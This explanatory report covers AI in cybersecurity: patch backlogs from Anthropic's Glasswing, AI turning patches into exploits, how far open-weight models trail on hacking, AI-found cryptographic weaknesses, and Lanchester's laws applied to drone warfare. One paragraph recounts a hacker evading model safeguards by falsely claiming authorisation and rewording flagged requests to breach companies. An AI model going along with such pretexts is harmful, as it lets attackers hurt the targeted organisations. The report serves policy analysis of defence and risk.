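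Repairs soon became the slow step. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious, Anthropic reported. Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself. Openwall (2026) recorded how many of those flaws it had reported and how many had patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| Flaws in open-source programs | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
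|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the flaws already reported. The count probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Checking the findings takes time too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws without this check, so the maintainers had to identify any false alarms themselves.

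Companies can repair their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic product used the generally available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the same head start may be long enough for a software company but far too short for a volunteer whose code that company uses.

The number of unpatched flaws may exaggerate the danger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that Anthropic's headline count of patches was 421, while its detailed ledger showed 202.

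Other companies caught up almost at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw two of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Others also knew about some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity found 18 that had already been patched, and VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Even small models can find some of the same flaws.

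### Why a patch starts a second race

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old code with the new and working out what the change was meant to prevent. This used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI speeds up building exploits from patches. Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Mozilla publishes the code of its patches before it sends users the finished update, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview would therefore have had the first exploit 18 days before users could install the update.

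The model also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, although Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. Each exploit cost about $2,000. In a typical company that uses Microsoft's automatic patching service, 90% of devices get a patch within seven days, and the service finishes the process by forcing a reboot on day 11.

Attackers no longer need a frontier model to work out an exploit from a software patch. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned patches from six Firefox releases into exploits before the updates reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and would need only one click from the victim.

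The formula for net time therefore overstates the defenders' advantage. In the first example, the patch comes out after three months and the last machine gets it after eight. If attackers can build an exploit from the patch within a day, that machine is exposed for almost five months instead of two. Only faster installation would shorten that period; a lead of a year wouldn't, because the attackers learn about the flaw from the patch rather than from a model as good as the defenders'.

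Companies have good reasons to install patches slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that they often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and that many patches require downtime. Factories and hospitals may be able to stop their machines only at set times. Real attackers are already quick. Digital Today reports that they exploited one flaw in a programming tool 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure.

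Xiao and colleagues point out, though, that an attacker who has an exploit still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their experiment didn't measure any of these steps.

### How far behind attackers' models are

Before a patch comes out, the lead still matters, and its length depends on how soon attackers can get a model as good as the defenders'. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

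The range comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

The other kind of test was a complete attack on a simulated network. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks and couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track during a long task. The networks also had no defenders.

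The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal willing to accept a few months' lag could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. However, more attempts help only if the model can get through the difficult steps.

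In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months, using GLM-5.3 and its own index of hacking ability. This is compatible with AISI's range, but the two estimates describe different moments. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models from before the jump in April 2026. A follower can nearly match the models that preceded a jump without having made any of the jump itself, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the April jump.

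Both estimates are mostly longer than the four months that Epoch AI found for general ability between January and May. Task length may explain part of the difference. On AISI's short tasks, the lag was four or five months, about the same as on general tests. It reached seven months only in the long attacks, where a small difference in reliability adds up over many steps.

These figures give a rough idea of how much time Project Glasswing had. If an open-weight model took 6 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview, it would have caught up between early October and early November 2026. By November 2, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

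For a model on general sale, the lag can be close to zero, because attackers can rent it and lie about what they are doing. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a low-skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests. With open-weight models, attackers don't even need to lie. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

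### When word leaks before the patch

Defenders can also lose their head start through a leak. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In the autumn of 2026, security researchers audited it with OpenAI's and Google's models and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked before the patches were released. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says that many people feared attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

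A rumor helps attackers because it tells them where to search. When Anthropic looked for flaws in OpenBSD, a thousand runs of the model cost almost $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50. Someone who wanted only that flaw and knew which file it was in could have skipped nearly all of the runs. A leak can therefore make up for a worse model or a smaller budget.

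PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Website owners may have installed the patches quickly, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Limiting access also protected some sites in the meantime, but that is much easier for a broadcaster than for a hospital that needs its systems to treat patients.

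### Why cryptography takes years to repair

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Fixing a programmer's mistake takes a few lines of code in one program, but if the mathematics is weak, every program that relies on it has to switch to a different method, and so does every program it communicates with.

Replacing a broken cryptographic method is easy only if nobody has started using it. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys after 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the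 work of breaking the method. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), and no user had to install anything.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their techniques secret. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

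*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor the government has named the affected methods or said whether the findings break them or only weaken them. Speculation followed, including fears that banks would be open to attack within weeks. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a method common in online finance.

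Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that neither could have kept them to itself for long. We can't tell how long, because they are also withholding the dates. They may not have found exactly the same weaknesses. Both are leading companies with models of similar ability, so their results are a poor guide to when a follower will succeed. But the security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has noticed it. It would be risky to assume that cryptographic flaws are an exception.

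The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, relies on different mathematics and is already available, but putting it everywhere takes years. In June 2026, the White House moved federal agencies' deadline for switching from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, instructed the agencies to carry this out. Google plans to finish in 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

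If a follower could repeat the discoveries and use them in real attacks seven months after December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish just in time, but an agency that finished at the end of 2030 would be exposed for almost three and a half years. Some equipment would stay exposed for longer. The US National Security Agency (2026) warns that owners may have to replace devices whose built-in cryptography they can't update.

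Switching encryption methods also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read when they can. If a spy copied a diplomat's message in 2025 that must stay secret until 2035, and the encryption method fails in 2030, the spy can read the message five years too early, even if the embassy switched to a better method in 2026. Defenders would have needed a lead of many years to protect such a message.

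The new post-quantum standards meant to replace older cryptography may weaken too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, according to Otto. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. Otto reports that officials now care as much about how easily an organization can replace its cryptography as about the cryptography's strength, because a lead of a few months may help if a system can switch in weeks.

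### Who decides who gets the head start

Restricted access gives a private company power over other people's security. By November, Anthropic knew of almost 33,000 possible flaws in open-source programs that it had not yet reported to their maintainers. Some are minor and some will turn out not to be real. But anyone with that list could probably break into many systems, so the people affected depend on Anthropic to use the list well and protect it from theft.

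They also have little means of checking. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the company withholds details and in effect asks people to "trust us". Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the finding hasn't changed. But the fingerprint doesn't reveal who else saw the finding in the meantime or whether Anthropic could have reported the flaw sooner.

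Anthropic's choice of partners also affected who got protection. An insurance company that writes its own software and can't use the restricted model gets no head start in finding its flaws. If it can't start until attackers have an equally good model, and needs the same eight months as the defenders in the first example, it is exposed for all eight. People who use a partner's software are better off. For example, everyone with Firefox received Mozilla's patches without needing access to Mythos Preview.

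The December findings similarly divided those who knew from those who had to guess. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't share the details. He advised people to assume that the two methods that protect most web traffic and card payments could be at risk. Other companies had to decide how much to spend based on that hint. Foreign governments have a further reason for concern, because the US government learned of the weaknesses early and the NSA's job includes intercepting foreign communications. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the weaknesses.

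Even a short delay before attackers get a model helps defenders who can finish their repairs in that time. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as Mozilla. Uren thinks that trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. He is probably right that such a time is coming.

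The more practical question is whether Anthropic should choose who gets early access. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. In October, it opened its most capable models to more security professionals, who can apply for three levels of access. That gives more defenders a head start, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. An independent body could make those decisions instead, but only while the developer let it use the model.

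## Whether the best model or the bigger budget wins in cyber security

A team may find more software flaws than its rivals because it has a better model, better software around the model, or more money to spend on running the model. The surrounding software chooses which code the model reads, lets it run programs and checks what it reports. If the model matters most, the few who have the best one gain power. If the surrounding software matters most, a skilled company can do as well with an open-weight model, and if money matters most, the team with the bigger budget wins.

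Project Glasswing can't show whether the better model or the bigger budget matters more, because Anthropic's partners got a new model and a large budget for running it at the same time. In May 2026, 21 major organizations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might also have found many of these flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

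### AISLE's tests of cheap models

In April 2026, the security company AISLE tested eight cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger take over certain machines through the network. AISLE showed each model the short section of the program that contained the flaw and asked whether the code was secure. Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognized the flaw, including an open-weight model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one model fully explained the other flaw, which was in OpenBSD and 27 years old. Another model, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code secure. Fort concluded that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model.

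Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part by picking one function out of millions of lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional security tester, adds that the OpenBSD prompt included a hint about what to look for. The programmer antirez tried the model that had explained the OpenBSD flaw and disputes that it understood anything. He thinks weak models name common types of mistake and are sometimes right by luck.

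The cheap models also raised many false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models on the repaired code three times each. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

AISLE asked the models how they would overcome the main obstacle that Mythos Preview had faced in exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, but didn't ask them to build a working exploit. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution, and AISLE didn't test the alternatives they suggested.

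### Scanning a whole operating system

Fort's *System Over Model* describes AISLE's answer to the first objection. AISLE wrote a simple program that sends every file of a project to a cheap model. The model describes the file, looks for common kinds of flaws, then reviews each finding several times and discards the doubtful ones. The program used OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, to scan about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings survived the reviews. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and found several real flaws, including one about 26 years old. FreeBSD's maintainers soon confirmed some of these flaws. The computing for this scan and all the related tests cost under $100.

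The surrounding software also reduced false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, had reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function every time AISLE showed it the function alone. It never did so inside the scanner, but it missed the real flaw in one run out of three, which it hadn't done before.

Other companies' results suggest that software can make up for a weaker model on simple flaws but not always on subtle ones. Boberg's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep gave five models the files with the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and only asked them to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none found either flaw. But one of the five, GPT-5.4, found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with AISLE's scanner. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that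 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw with Vidoc's setup, for under $30 a file, but only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw.

AISLE's $100 doesn't include the cost of checking the findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for comparing the cost of the whole process at a given quality. Suppose a cheap model's search costs $100 and produces 400 findings, 10 of them real, and an expert who charges $100 an hour takes an hour to check each one. Each real flaw then costs about $4,000. If a better model's search costs $10,000 but produces 20 findings, 18 of them real, each real flaw costs about $670.

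AISLE also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells a system that can use many companies' models to find and fix flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos "marketing hype", is an adviser to the company. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells Mythos.

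### More passes or a better model

Cheap models gain a lot from being run several times and combined with one another. In *HoF-Bench*, AISLE's researchers Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight programs. The models were given the files that contained the flaws but no description of the flaws. The best model found 65 flaws in four passes, for $128. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70, for $66, because each model found flaws that the others had missed. Even with background notes on each file, all ten models missed 11 flaws, nine of them in programs written in C, the language used for most operating systems. The test probably overstates how well cheap models perform, because an AI system had already found every flaw in it.

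The best model doesn't lead at finding every kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find flaws that let one user open another's records by changing an identification number. Mythos came 15th out of 17 setups in the share of flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep sells a competing product, and it used Mythos through a service that looks for many kinds of flaw at once and graded Mythos's answers by a different method.

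The gap is much larger when the search is long and hard. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how many flaws seven models could find in 12 core parts of Windows. The models had no source code or hints, and each could write up to 3 million tokens per search. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 flaws each, while the leading closed models found 25 to 116.

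Spending more widened that gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 22 flaws in the second million tokens of its searches and 43 in the third. In the third million, xAI's Grok 4.7 found only one more and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two. DeepSeek's model was still the cheapest per flaw. Its searches cost a twentieth as much as Grok's, but Kim and colleagues estimated that software companies would pay $68,000 in rewards for its findings and $57,500 for Grok's.

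Their results also show the limits of AISLE's plan to have cheap models read everything. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same function but never reported a flaw there. Good tools mattered too, as GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws without the program that turns Windows's machine code into a readable form.

### The Last Ones

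Breaking into a network takes many steps, and an attacker who can't get past one of them never reaches the rest. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs of 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The token budget was the same, so a bigger budget can't explain the improvement.

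Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model here too. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, nine attempts with Kimi K3 have about the same chance of at least one success as one attempt with the newer Mythos Preview. The open-weight GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, so more attempts might not help it.

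Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's simulation, where the model starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms has no consequences. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Repeated attempts are also much riskier on a real network, because each one may alert the defenders, whereas someone looking for flaws in a program can search a private copy as often as their budget allows without being noticed.

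### Breunig's spending contest

The best models in AISI's tests were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) concluded that security is becoming a spending contest in which defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work, the system behind Bitcoin, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error and the owner of the most computing power wins most often.

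Breunig estimated that each of Mythos Preview's attempts had cost $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, shows that this was far too high, because Breunig had priced all 100 million tokens as output, which costs five times as much as input. Crosley estimates a few hundred dollars per attempt, since Opus 4.6's runs cost about $85 and Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high. The lower cost means that many more people can afford to attack, but it doesn't refute Breunig's argument, because it helps both sides.

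antirez makes a more basic objection. In proof of work, enough computing always finds the answer. In a search for flaws, repeated runs eventually turn up everything the model is able to notice, and after that only a more intelligent model finds more. The Windows tests fit this, since Grok and DeepSeek's model had almost stopped finding flaws while GPT-6 Sol was speeding up.

A simple example shows when each of them is right. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same open-source program, which has 100 hidden flaws. Each run of a model costs $100 and has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. Defenders search first and fix whatever they find. Then an attacker with the same model spends $30,000 on 300 runs.

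| Defenders' runs | Cost per company | Flaws left on average | Attacker's chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $3.00 | 4.9 | 99% |
| 760 | $7.60 | 0.05 | under 5% |

Defenders need to spend more than an attacker does, because the attacker needs only one of the flaws the defenders miss. If they spend about two and a half times as much, they probably leave nothing to find, and even an attacker with unlimited money has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. Twenty attackers who keep their findings secret would spend $600,000 in total on the same search, and the chance that any of them succeeds would still be under 5%. So defenders who search first don't have to outspend all the attackers combined.

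The companies also share the cost. If each had written its own program with just as many flaws, each would pay $76,000 for the same protection, or $760 million in total. Breunig and Willison (2026) both argue that open-source software becomes more valuable for this reason. Breunig adds that attackers will also spend more on a program that many companies use. In the example, the extra spending gains attackers almost nothing as long as they have the same model as the defenders.

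The result is very different if the attacker has a better model. Suppose the defenders' model can never find one particular flaw among the 100, while the attacker's model has a 1% chance of finding it on each run. The attacker then has a 95% chance of finding it within 300 runs, however much the defenders have spent.

The example also assumes that someone pays for the search, that every user installs the fixes and that nobody adds new code. Large companies can pay. Palo Alto Networks spent over $1 million on tokens to find more than two dozen critical flaws in its own code with Mythos, according to SecurityWeek. But a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies use can't pay for such a search unless some of those companies contribute.

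### Where the best model matters most

Breadth helps most in the first search for flaws, especially simple ones, because a search can cover many files at once and a missed flaw may turn up on the next pass. Several AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before its maintainers tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The earlier tools seem to have found nearly everything it could.

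Having the best model helps most with exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that in one of these tests, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program through 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so through one or two. Even this lead didn't last long. In September, Anthropic found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Crosley.

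Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. According to Crosley, AISI used under £1,000 of tokens in its whole project to search a copy of its own research platform, but its most experienced engineers had to pick out the reports that mattered. A defender with a limited budget may therefore do best by searching everything with several cheap models and paying for the best one only to check what they find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* likewise expects open-weight models to be most useful for parts of the work, such as filtering code and drafting repairs.

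## Better weapons against more weapons

Armies, like security teams, have to choose between a few excellent tools and many adequate ones. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that the quality needed to make up for a lack of numbers depends on whether everyone can fight at once.

Call the sizes of two armies A and B. Each of A's soldiers destroys enemies at rate a, and each of B's at rate b. If all of them can see and shoot at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

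A′ = −bB and B′ = −aA.

The quantities aA² and bB² then fall at the same rate, 2abAB, so the difference between them stays constant, and the side that starts with the larger quantity wins. A side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

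In a narrow tunnel, where soldiers can only fight one against one, the extra soldiers just wait their turn. Numbers also count for less when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a crowded area is easier to hit:

A′ = −bAB and B′ = −aAB.

In both situations, B loses a soldiers for every b that A loses, however many are present. The difference aA − bB therefore stays the same, and strength is quality multiplied by numbers, a result known as the linear law.

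Suppose 100 units of quality 4 fight 300 units of quality 1:

| | Strength of the better force | Strength of the larger force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 4 × 100² = 40,000 | 1 × 300² = 90,000 | The larger force wins with about 224 left |
| Linear law | 4 × 100 = 400 | 1 × 300 = 300 | The better force wins with 25 left |

The square law suits aimed fire in the open, such as a tank battle in a desert. The linear law suits duels, and artillery fire into a forest when the gunners don't know exactly where anyone is.

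### RAND's case for quantity

Burdette and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the square law to argue that AI favors numbers. Their paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, considers how AI might change four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They call their assessment preliminary.

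ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from RAND researchers in which one air force has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The researchers suggest that nobody can expect a much larger advantage over a sophisticated opponent. If so, slightly more than three times as many aircraft should always be enough to win.

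In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. Robotic aircraft may change that, because they need no life support or pilot training and can sit in storage for years like missiles. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 fighters, so the winning side in the example spends a third less than the loser. To be worth the money, a fighter that costs 4.7 times as much as a drone has to be 22 times as lethal under the square law, but only 4.7 times as lethal under the linear law.

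The drones could still lose. They need 900 aircraft to match the fighters, so they lose if more than 50 of the 950 fail to reach the battle. If half the drones arrive late, the fighters can defeat each half in turn and have about 200 aircraft left. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that Lanchester's equations also leave out the weather, equipment failures and mistakes of real battles. And air combat may not follow the square law, since aircraft often fight in small groups. Under the linear law, the 300 fighters would win with 194 left.

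Getting every drone to the battle at once is hardest over long distances. Sharp's *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* models how often uncrewed American aircraft could take off during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the 2030s. Their combat value varied greatly with how commanders used them and where they were based. If a drone needs a runway close to the fighting, someone has to defend that runway.

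The side that wants large numbers of drones also has to keep them cheap. Burdette and colleagues warn the Pentagon against adding feature after feature to each one. If extra features doubled the price, the same budget would buy 475 drones instead of 950, and each would have to be four times as lethal to keep the force as strong.

### Precise mass and the ability to adopt it

For decades, the United States was almost the only country that could hit distant targets accurately with conventional weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Stealth and Scale* that others failed to catch up because they needed satellites, aircraft and guided missiles that worked together, most of which were very expensive, and highly trained people to use them.

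Horowitz and Schwartz argue that these barriers have fallen and that war has entered an era of "precise mass", in which cheap uncrewed weapons are both numerous and accurate. Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, can produce four million drones a year. The Houthis, a militant group in Yemen, have used Iranian drones and their own versions of them to disrupt shipping in the Red Sea.

An Iranian Shahed drone, which flies into its target and explodes, costs roughly $10,000 to $50,000. Horowitz and Schwartz consider Shaheds affordable even if only 10 or 20% of them hit their targets. At 10%, each hit costs $100,000 to $500,000, while an American air-launched missile can cost $2 million. But the missile carries a much larger warhead, and some targets, such as a deep bunker, would survive any number of Shaheds.

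Horowitz had earlier developed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that who benefits from a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favor rich, established powers, while cheap ones that require new habits give newcomers an opening because they have fewer old habits to give up. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI and expected commercially developed AI to spread quickly, which would make it hard for the first mover to keep its advantage.

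Cheap drones fit the theory fairly well. Money is no longer much of an obstacle, but a force still has to train operators, replace losses every week and let junior soldiers make decisions. In a talk summarized by NSI (2020), Horowitz said the main obstacles to military innovation are often organizational rather than financial or technical. A country that leads in AI can therefore still have an army that uses it badly.

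### Biddle's case for skill

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks how soldiers fight matters more than their weapons. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he argues that armies learned to survive modern firepower during the First World War by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while others fired to make the enemy take cover. Forces that do this well lose far fewer people to almost any weapon. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle also listed six inventions, from dynamite to the atom bomb, whose effect on war people had overestimated.

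Lanchester's laws help explain why skill could matter so much. Soldiers who hide and spread out force the enemy to fire at areas instead of at people, which moves the fight from the square law toward the linear law. In the example of 100 against 300, this shift turns the smaller force's defeat into a victory without any change in either side's weapons.

The start of the war in Ukraine supports Biddle's argument. In February 2022, Russia had the larger and more sophisticated force, with more ammunition and better armored vehicles. A Hoover Institution essay attributes Ukraine's survival to tactical skill and operational competence. In *Back In the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) found that the tools used in Ukraine were sometimes new but the results mostly were not, because both armies adapted to each new threat.

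Others have applied the argument to drones. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, recall the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. Drones may likewise look unbeatable because the armies facing them move badly. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, goes further and says small drones have not affected strategic outcomes.

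That conclusion is too strong. Both sides in Ukraine have drones, so a stalemate doesn't show that drones are unimportant. Each side's drones may matter a great deal but largely offset the other's, in which case an army that gave them up would soon be in trouble. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* describes the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon's middle position. He thinks drones have revolutionized close combat along Ukraine's 600-mile front, where hardly anyone can move unobserved, but that this doesn't justify redesigning every part of an armed force.

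### What drones achieve in Ukraine

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target through a camera. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that an army can build more than 130 of them for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeds, that is 13 hits for the same price. The drones also fly more than four times as far as a Javelin. One pilot can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to fire back. Drones reportedly account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks.

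The published totals are harder to interpret. Four million drones a year is about 333,000 a month, but Horowitz and Schwartz also report that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month. The production figure is factory capacity, the loss figure may exclude drones designed to explode, and neither measures how many drones hit a target.

By one account cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail, because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. This is a strong reason to put AI on the drone, since a drone that can recognize its target and steer itself for the last part of the flight doesn't need a radio link during that time. In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners to train this kind of AI.

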